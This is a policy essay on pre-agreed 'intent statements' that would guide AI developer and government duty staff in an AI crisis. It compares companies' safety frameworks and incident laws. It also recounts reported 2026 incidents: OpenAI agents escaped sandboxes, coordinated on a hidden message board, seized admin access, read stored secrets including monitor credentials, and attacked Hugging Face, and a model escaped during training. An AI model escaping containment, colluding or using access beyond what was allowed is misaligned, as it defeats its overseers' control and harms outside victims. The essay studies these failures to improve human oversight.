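# Intent statements for AI crises: what developers and governments could agree in advance

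## What an intent statement is and why one might be needed

An intent statement is a short text that an organisation's leaders agree before a crisis, so that staff who cannot reach them will know the leaders' goals and priorities, what staff may not do, and what outcome the leaders would accept. Armies have long used something similar, called commander's intent. Intent statements might also help frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) and governments in an AI crisis, meaning a fast-moving event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and decisions cannot wait for normal procedure.

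Suppose that at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, two engineers on shift at such a company see that a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, has left its sealed test environment and logged in to the servers of a firm that handles hospital records. The engineers ring the head of security and then the chief executive, but neither answers. They can stop the test, which may wipe the only record of what the agents did and leave copies running elsewhere. They can cut the research network off from the internet, which would ruin an expensive training run. They can warn the records firm, which would mean admitting to the break-in on the company's behalf. Or they can keep ringing. Any of these would be defensible, and which one the engineers choose will depend on what they think their bosses care about.

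The scene is invented, but it resembles two reported incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Another agent got out in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

### The military original

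*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how commanders direct their forces, gives the standard account of commander's intent. This intent is a concise expression of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates reach that end state "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

The purpose is the reason for acting, and it has to include what the higher commander wants to achieve, not just the "why" in a unit's own mission. Key tasks are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform. They are not tied to a particular unit, and subordinates use them as a guide when the plan no longer fits. The end state is the set of conditions the army wants for its own force, in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civilians, when the operation ends.

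The U.S. Army advises that a commander's intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two echelons down should easily remember and understand it. A battalion commander, for example, writes for platoons. Commanders prepare the text personally and deliver it face to face when they can, so that people can ask what it means. The Army's manual reprints part of Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman, which shows how brief an intent can be. Grant asked Sherman to move against Johnston's army, "to break it up", to get as far into the enemy's country as possible and to damage its war resources, and he left the method to Sherman. Sherman wrote back six days later with a plan, and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

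The American services have not agreed on which parts of an intent statement are essential. The Marine Corps requires an end state but not a purpose, as Ettore explained in *Commander's Intent Defined*. According to Leakey (2015), in *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, the Army removed key tasks from its doctrine in 2010 because too many commanders had turned them into long lists that obscured what was key, then restored them in 2012. A company committee would probably be at least as likely to write a long list. Ettore also warned against useless lines such as "we will attack vigorously", and "we will act responsibly" would be similarly useless in a company's statement.

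A developer could not simply copy the form of commander's intent, which accompanies an operation already ordered and goes to people also bound by the law of war and rules of engagement. An intent statement for an AI crisis would go unused, perhaps for a year, and then apply to an event that nobody had described. A closer precedent is a passage in the Army's 1905 regulations, which recommended letters of guidance instead of detailed orders where the author "cannot completely forecast" the circumstances.

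A civilian intent statement keeps the purpose and end state of the military version. Its key tasks are better called "key priorities", meaning the few things the organisation as a whole must achieve or protect, in order of importance. It also needs two parts that the military version can leave to other documents. The limits state what staff may not do even in pursuit of the purpose. The trigger sets the conditions under which staff may act on the statement without asking. The readers are the duty staff, meaning the engineers, security staff or officials on shift when the crisis starts. Often their first decision will be whether to halt a training run, a test or a deployed model.

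### Documents that look similar

An intent statement could be mistaken for several kinds of text that developers already have. In the table below, the mission line is from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the safety-framework line condenses a rule in the same document. The playbook line paraphrases a step in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other two lines are invented, although *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a delegation much like the one shown, in which even low-level technical staff can pause a training run but anything longer needs senior sign-off.

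| Document | What it settles | Example line |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | What the organisation is for | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." |
| Playbook | The steps for a foreseen kind of incident | "If you cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, pause the activity." |
| Delegation of authority | Who has the legal power to decide | "The security engineer on shift may halt any training run for up to 12 hours." |
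| Safety framework | How the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models | "We will not deploy a model until its remaining risk is acceptable." |
| Intent statement | What leaders want when staff must choose without them | "Stop the harm to outsiders first. We accept losing the run, the model and the launch date." |

The two engineers could read the first four documents and still not know what to do. The mission rules out none of their options. The safety-framework line concerns deployment, and nobody has deployed this model. The playbook includes a useful instruction to pause the test but doesn't cover the hospital firm or the evidence. The delegation makes a halt lawful, but they wouldn't know from it whether the chief executive would want one.

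An intent statement, by contrast, gives nobody any legal power, so engineers who know what their leaders want may still have no right to do it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that control over an AI system depends on identifiable people who have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped. An intent statement can save some time, but the information, authority and independence have to come from elsewhere. A company that wrote the statement without delegating authority would have achieved very little.

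### Four ways to be out of reach

"Leaders cannot be reached" covers at least four situations, and they have different remedies.

Leaders may be asleep, on a flight or on holiday when a crisis happens. The intruders in the July incident moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. Paging solves the problem only if that responder is allowed to decide what to do.

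Leaders may be available but cut off from staff, because the communication channel is down or staff have no reason to trust it. OpenAI found that during the same intrusion, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. After a breach like that, staff cannot tell whether a chat message telling them to leave the servers running came from the chief executive. A backup channel that the agents cannot access would help, if someone set it up beforehand.

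Reaching everyone by phone may not be enough, because some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions (Gruetzemacher 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). An intent statement helps when an engineer on shift can act in ten minutes but executives would need two hours. If the damage takes thirty seconds, only an automatic stop will work. OpenAI is working on one that would end evaluations when paged staff fail to respond.

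In the last case, leaders may be reachable and have enough time but still be unable to decide, because they are divided or because it is unclear who the leaders are. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the company had two interim chief executives before he returned within the week. A government can be in a similar position between an election and a handover. An intent statement written beforehand might help where a paging rota would not, but its standing is also weakest in this case, since one faction or the incoming leader may disown it.

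### The argument and where it could fail

The case for having an intent statement rests on five premises:

1. In some AI crises, decisions will fall due before staff can reach anyone entitled to make them.
2. Set rules will not settle all of those decisions.
3. Staff will then guess what their leaders want.
4. A text that the leaders agreed in advance makes the guess better.
5. The gain is larger than the harm from misuse of the text.

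AI companies will probably face some decisions before anyone with the authority to make them can be reached. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that consequential go/no-go decisions still rest with a few senior people, such as chief scientists and chief executives. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, and its staff read around 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that its automated monitors flag each week. A company could avoid this gap if it always had someone with full authority awake and on a secure line, or if its systems reliably stopped themselves. Both are possible. The gap could also close if companies let agents make go/no-go decisions too, which the paper expects may happen soon. An AI would then be the one reading the intent statement at 3 a.m. Even if the gap is rare, a statement is worth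 having because a paragraph takes little effort to write.

If halting were always possible, safe and sufficient, the rule "when in doubt, halt" would cover every case, and nobody would need to know what the leaders wanted. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that halting is enough. Stopping AI agents at one point may leave the activity running at another, and a capable system may work around the attempt. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume, all of which must still be decided after an engineer halts a system. But these gaps are weak evidence that rules can't cover every case, because legislators and companies could write fuller ones. Better evidence would be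 incidents that a competent playbook writer had failed to foresee.

Staff might follow their own conscience or do nothing, rather than guess what their leaders want. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. The man died ten days later. A statement of intent would not have helped those riders, because they had no employer whose wishes they needed to work out. If duty staff freeze for the same reasons, the remedy is practice. But a statement could help an engineer who hesitates because halting the flagship run might end their career, since that engineer is guessing what the leaders want.

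Whether an intent statement would help depends on its text and on the people who sign it. A reader commenting on Leakey's article imagined the broader purpose of the Normandy landings as defeating the Nazi regime, which is true but of no use to a company commander on the beach. An intent statement could be just as lofty, or it could repeat what staff already know. It could also misreport what leaders want, since executives who expect regulators to read it have a reason to sound more cautious than they are, and staff who suspect this will discount it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which decide while everyone is calm the price level at which trading will stop. This is a good argument for deciding early but a weaker one for deciding in prose, because the exchange's rule is a number that nobody has to interpret. Researchers have tested how well army officers act on written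 intent, so the premise that people can act on it does not have to rest on analogy.

An intent statement could be misused. An employee with a grudge might invoke it to wreck a project, or an intruder might fake the trigger so that the company shuts itself down. Leaders might also prefer a vague statement that leaves the night shift to take the blame. Honest mistakes could do harm too. Perez notes that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people on it. Cutting off a model that hospitals rely on could do more harm.

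How much harm this could do depends mostly on what the statement permits. If it permits only steps that someone can quickly reverse, the downside is small. At the far end of Gruetzemacher's scale of responses, governments shut down power infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting a duty officer to do that on the authority of a single paragraph. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for a modest statement but probably false for a sweeping one.

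### Published examples

A small search in late 2026 found no published intent statement for an AI crisis from any developer or government. It consisted of a few queries of the web and of research papers, and did not cover Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's or any government's own documents. Such a statement may well exist, in public or in a company's internal files.

The closest text found is the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Under this rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is a clear playbook step, but it includes no statement of purpose, ranking of priorities or end state. In a technical report the same month, OpenAI also undertook to clarify who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems or approve their return. OpenAI's framework describes the company's AI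 Safety Incident Response Plan but does not reproduce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that Anthropic has committed to internal procedures for incidents, including pausing training. Either OpenAI's plan or Anthropic's procedures could contain a paragraph of intent. Among documents from outside the companies, Gruetzemacher lists response frameworks from the research organisation RAND and a playbook from Apollo Research. Recent work on AI also uses commander's intent, but to direct machines rather than crisis responders. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a human commander states the intent and an uncrewed vehicle carries it out.

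## What developers and governments tell their staff now

Staff at the leading developers can already consult published rules, even without an intent statement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with safety frameworks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here because those companies train the strongest models. California, New York and the European Union also have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, and a few national plans mention AI emergencies.

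The two engineers with the escaped agents would need to know who may order a halt, who stands in if that person does not answer, what to protect first, and when the crisis counts as over. They could learn fairly clearly from the published documents who decides in normal times but would find very little else there.

### Who may order a halt

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, a long risk assessment, every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and how it should affect training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

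Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes all final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Leaders may act without the group, and the board may reverse their decisions. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

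All three companies designed these arrangements for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. If the chief executive doesn't answer the phone on launch day, the model stays unreleased, which is the safe outcome. In an incident, the agents keep running until somebody stops them, so the same chain of command can make the emergency worse unless staff further down are allowed to stop the agents on their own.

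Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's two frameworks identify those people. OpenAI comes closest in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which describes response teams that investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. The teams can presumably halt something, but a reader cannot tell whether an engineer on shift could stop the company's flagship training run.

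OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. But if that decision takes two hours of phone calls, stopping the model faster will make almost no difference.

The normal chain of command can produce a halt when the problem emerges slowly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that after several days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, the company concluded one night that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. By the next day it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and nobody had needed to act before the leaders could be reached.

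### When nobody answers

Of OpenAI and Anthropic, only OpenAI provides for a stand-in, with the words "a person designated by them." That might be enough, since the chief executive could designate a duty officer for every night of the year, with full power to halt anything. But the framework does not require a designation in advance, or require anyone to tell the night shift who the designated person is.

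Anthropic's policy does not provide a deputy for either of its two decision-makers, or a rule for when staff can reach only one of them or the two disagree. The Responsible Scaling Officer could probably order a halt alone, since the job includes approving development decisions and deciding how to interpret the policy. In a crisis, however, an engineer would have to infer this from a list of the officer's duties.

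OpenAI once planned to do more. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for a "fast-track process for handling emergency scenarios" (OpenAI, 2023). If a severe risk developed rapidly, the Preparedness team, which measured dangerous capabilities day to day, could ask the group to process its report urgently. The group's chair was also to coordinate with the company's leaders on any immediate reaction.

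The beta framework also provided for safety drills at least once a year. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" and work out good default responses to foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to find out whether those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. A company would have to do much the same to make an intent statement work.

OpenAI kept the fast track almost word for word in the 2025 revision, but replaced "the Preparedness team can request" with "we can request". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The new wording may have proved useful because the clause works whether or not the team exists, though it is no longer any particular team's job to invoke it.

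Even in its original form, the fast track would not have helped the two engineers much, because it only speeds up a committee's review. A request goes to the advisory group, the group makes a recommendation, and the leaders decide. The process has no time limit, and nobody gains the power to act if the leaders don't respond.

OpenAI dropped the drills in the 2025 version, announcing in the change log that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI called this approach more durable, and it probably is for checking safeguards. But red-teaming mainly tests whether a safeguard holds, while a drill tests whether people know whom to call and what to switch off once it has failed, as OpenAI's containment did in July 2026.

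Anthropic dropped a similar commitment. Under the heading "Readiness" in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company undertook to write internal procedures for three kinds of incident:

- pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold
- a security incident involving model weights, the files that make up a trained model
- severe jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or other vulnerabilities in a released model, with restricted access as a fallback in an emergency

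It also committed to running exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recorded this commitment in 2025, but version 3.4 does not include it.

Anthropic may have moved the commitment to another document. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now leaves some legal duties to separate texts. One of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, was written for California's law and, according to Anthropic, covers how the company responds to safety incidents. So the missing paragraph doesn't prove that the exercises stopped. Still, within about a year each company had removed a public promise to practise for emergencies from its main safety framework.

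OpenAI could restore its promise when it revises the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the revision was under way, and a search in December found no finished version. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. Adding a line to that documentation naming who may halt the run at night would take almost no effort.

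### What to protect, and when to resume

The developers' priorities are also hard to apply in a hurry. Anthropic calls reducing the risks from its models "a top priority", but does not list the other top priorities. In its Risk Reports, it has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Experts with weeks to write can reasonably be asked to do this, but an engineer cannot do it in ten minutes.

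Anthropic has softened its wording on halting its own work. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now commits only to "strongly consider" a pause, except in a few scenarios that depend on what rivals do. The new wording may be a more honest description of what Anthropic's leaders would do, but it is less useful to someone who has to guess what they would want in an emergency.

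Both companies have at some point written that they would prefer the least disruptive measure that is still safe enough. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that among temporary safeguards that met the safety criteria, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. OpenAI's advisory group is to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. In 2023 OpenAI also described pausing as a last resort, though a potentially necessary one.

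This preference for minimal disruption is in tension with OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026, which favours a pause when responders are in doubt. The two are compatible because the advisory group has time to look for a precise remedy and the responders do not. But readers have to work that out for themselves, and a cautious employee who remembers the older texts could easily conclude that the company dislikes halts. One sentence from the leadership, telling staff to prefer the narrow fix when there is time and to halt when there is not, would settle the question.

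None of this would help the engineers choose between warning the hospital-records firm, preserving evidence of what the agents did and saving the training run. They might even wonder whether the event was serious enough to count. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines severe harm to include risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A break-in at one company would probably fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI's unpublished incident plan covers a wider range of events, so the threshold should not stop anyone from responding, but someone who had read only the public framework could be misled.

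Developers have written clearer rules for ending planned pauses. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could redeploy a withdrawn model once the model met the required deployment standard, and could restart training once the matching security standard was in place. The Astra pause had a similar condition, since it applied to activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

Neither company has published such a test for incidents. OpenAI says that after an investigation it fixes the root causes and may hold a retrospective, but it does not say what must be true before it turns the system back on. An incident is harder to close than a planned pause. If agents have copied themselves to someone else's servers, a developer cannot establish that the danger has passed by meeting a security standard on its own systems.

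### What the law requires

Two US state laws and an EU code set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. The statute sets a shorter deadline for imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

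| Rules | Kind of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
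| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

All of these are duties to inform an authority. A developer could let the agents run all weekend and still meet every deadline in the table. The 24-hour rule comes closest to the timescale of a crisis, but even that report would probably come after the most important decisions.

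The definitions also leave gaps. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model also counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at the records firm might meet neither condition. It would fit more easily under the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. An intent statement could make clear that engineers should not have to settle how to classify an incident before they warn the victim.

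California's law may also discourage companies from publishing clear emergency commitments. Developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face financial penalties if they break the commitments in it. If a company wrote, "Any engineer on shift may halt any run, and we will accept the cost," and a manager then overruled an engineer, the company might have broken the law. A company lawyer would probably prefer "we triage and escalate incidents as appropriate", which is close to what OpenAI published. If so, companies would do better to keep an intent statement internal, or to promise in it only what leaders are sure to honour.

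### What governments have planned for themselves

Governments have done less to prepare their own officials. China's revised national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security among the risks authorities should prepare for. In the United States, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies add AI to their existing playbooks for cyber incidents. Neither document includes instructions for the official who would receive a warning. A RAND report on loss-of-control emergencies, also published in July 2025, found that governments and developers lacked both a shared understanding of what such an emergency is and agreed ways to escalate a warning.

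The developers' published commitments do little to close that gap. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety indicator, stated that the company "aims to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses unmitigated, material risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a commitment to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Neither commitment specifies which office to call, which may be closed on a Sunday, and both cover what a model can do rather than an incident in progress.

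Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and later publishes anonymised summaries. The law does not make its staff responsible for containing incidents. An official who learned that AI agents were out of control on a hospital supplier's servers would have to improvise as much as the engineers, with less technical knowledge and possibly no legal power to order a halt. A government's intent statement would therefore need different content from a developer's. It might cover whom to warn, which services to protect, and how far to press a company that refuses to stop.

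### The documents compared

| Document | Who may order a halt | If they cannot be reached | What comes first | When it is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No provision | Reducing risk is "a top priority" | No provision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Chief executive or designated person | The designated person, if there is one; a fast track to the advisory group | Reduce severe harm, with as little disruption as possible | No provision |
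| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Response teams, without named posts | No provision | No ranking | Fixes to root causes follow the investigation, with no test for restarting |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils approve responses | None found | None found | None found |
| Incident rules in California, New York and the EU | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Reporting on time | Left to the developer |

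The most serious gap is in the column on leaders who cannot be reached. A company can fix most of it by delegating authority, without an intent statement. But the columns on priorities and on the end of the crisis concern what leaders want, which staff cannot learn from a rota or a delegation of authority.

OpenAI also doesn't mention the victims of a break-in by its own agents when it considers whether to contact outsiders. It covers that question under external reporting, which is mainly about legal duties to authorities. A warning to the victim may be the most useful message duty staff can send in the first hour, but it is also the one they are least likely to send without permission, because it admits fault.

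### Plans that outsiders cannot see

A company could object, with some justification, that all this concerns public documents, where nobody should expect to find emergency instructions. OpenAI has not published its AI safety incident plan or its cybersecurity plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that, by OpenAI's account, its arrangements include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several teams. The same survey found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, though a company that size very likely has some arrangement in place.

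There are also good reasons for secrecy. An intruder who knew exactly which alert leads to a shutdown could trigger it on purpose or stay just below its threshold. Anyone who knew which people can stop a training run could try to bribe or impersonate them. AI agents could exploit the same details, and a plan on the public web is likely to end up in their training data.

These reasons apply most to triggers, contact details and technical steps, which should stay private. The plan's purpose, priorities and acceptable end state are much less sensitive. A thief would probably gain nothing from learning that a company would rather lose a training run than let its agents harm a hospital. A rival or hostile state that wanted to provoke a costly shutdown might gain a little, which is a reason to publish the priorities without the triggers.

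Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's duty staff did not know the answers either. If they had, keeping the answers from the public would not matter much. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause activity, although it already had an incident plan. Either the plan left that point open or staff had found it unclear.

Outsiders could check a secret plan without publishing it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an independent review of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. A reviewer could read the incident procedures, then call the night shift and ask who may order a halt. That would have been a natural test while the policy included the readiness commitment, but version 3.4 contains no such commitment for a reviewer to check.

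## OpenAI's containment failures of 2026 and the staff response

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time the agents kept working or soon resumed. This supports the case for intent statements if clearer guidance from leaders would have led staff to stop the agents, but a short statement from the chief executive would have changed very little if staff lacked information or working tools.

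Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, is an outside study of the agents, but it does not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from July 7 or later, after the early warnings.

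### The early warnings

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. OpenAI did not name the team in its summary of the incident or say whether the team told anyone.

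On Saturday, June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found the message board and saw that the agents were using the same internal service to probe the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody had to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had to make the decision, but the report does not identify them.

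Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed that internal service. The next day, responders opened a security incident and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

As a response to a security problem, this was quick and competent. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, even though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and just after midnight UTC agents were back on the internet.

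### How OpenAI found out what its agents had done

The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday, July 11, and Monday, July 13. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face responded without knowing whose agents had attacked it. It replaced stolen credentials, and *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that it also used a Chinese open-source model in its defence. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

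OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, just after five in the morning in San Francisco. This time the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime the agents had gained control of part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.

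The link to Hugging Face emerged almost by accident on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

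Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had ended. They then found another version and shut it down on July 29.

### The rules adopted in August

OpenAI first described its 30-minute rule on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine what agents do and, where possible, their reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behavior. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes from the page to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after detection before anyone had to stop it.

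Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 continuing was apparently the default. The rule also takes a lot of computing power to operate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI also decided to centralise its incident response. It said the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the existing categories of safety and security incidents, so several specialist teams might have to work together to recognise it. The company promised to add a new protocol to its incident plan, covering what staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who makes decisions, including decisions about warning affected outsiders.

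The August post also disclosed the first training pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, because of the July attack and the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities.

OpenAI let individual jobs restart once they met the new security requirements, and some restarted within weeks. The largest planned training run had to wait until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and produced "more evidence of alignment". The post does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

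### The September escape

On Sunday, September 20, another research model got out of its isolated environment during training. Zinner (2026) recounts in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that the model's task was to work out who had written a blog post. It contacted a public chatbot, confirmed that it could get an answer, and then sent 18 more questions. Most were about the author, but in four it asked for help browsing the web or getting out by a different route.

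The escape was much less harmful than the July attack, but it tested the new rules. OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed to end the run, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch.

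If the alert counted as severe, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape. The run actually lasted around two hours longer. It is hard to tell how much of the delay staff caused. They may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked, or tried to stop the run and found they couldn't, or spent the time arguing about whether it mattered. An intent statement would help only in the last case.

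| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First sighting of the message board to the opening of a security incident | About 40 days |
| Restart of the cyber tests to the agents' return to the internet | A day at most |
| Return to the internet to the July 19 alert | 11½ days |
| July 19 alert to the first attempt to stop runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First attempt to stop runs to the shutdown of the last known version | 10 days |
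| September escape to alert | 15 minutes |
| September alert to the end of the run | About 2½ hours |

The press's count of OpenAI's escapes is imprecise. Coverage called the September escape the company's second, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes a separate case in which the company paused internal use of a model and rebuilt its safeguards.

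### The second pause and the restart

OpenAI paused training again after the September escape. Kahn reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient. This counts against the August terms for individual jobs, because a run could restart under the new controls and still not be contained.

OpenAI ended its second pause on October 1, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. That was at most eleven days after the escape. OpenAI had called only three days earlier for safety documentation before any such training continued, so it probably did not hold the restart to a finished version of that standard.

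The clearest new condition was that frontier training would have no internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on October 23 it had met this condition. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes new offline environments and an effort to have the company's strongest models attack them. The models still found ways out, which such tests are meant to reveal. On October 22, METR and Redwood had announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

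It is unclear whether the largest training run, on hold since August, ever met the August terms. Outsiders cannot check "more evidence of alignment", and a company under commercial pressure could decide at almost any time that it had enough. Zinner asks whether a lab that has lost control of a model should alone decide when to try again. Even if it should, a test written before the incident would be harder to weaken than one written during an expensive pause.

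### Signs that staff missed and signs they saw

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covered OpenAI's technical report, said that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. An intent statement can help only with the failure to act, because it is useful only to people who have noticed a warning and must decide what to do about it.

The June 27 decision is the best example of one that an intent statement might have changed. The on-call staff had the evidence, and stopping a test run would have been a small loss compared with what followed. They apparently thought the activity was not serious, perhaps because they expected to see hacking in a hacking test. A line such as "we would rather lose any test than leave agents outside their boundary" would have addressed that mistake directly.

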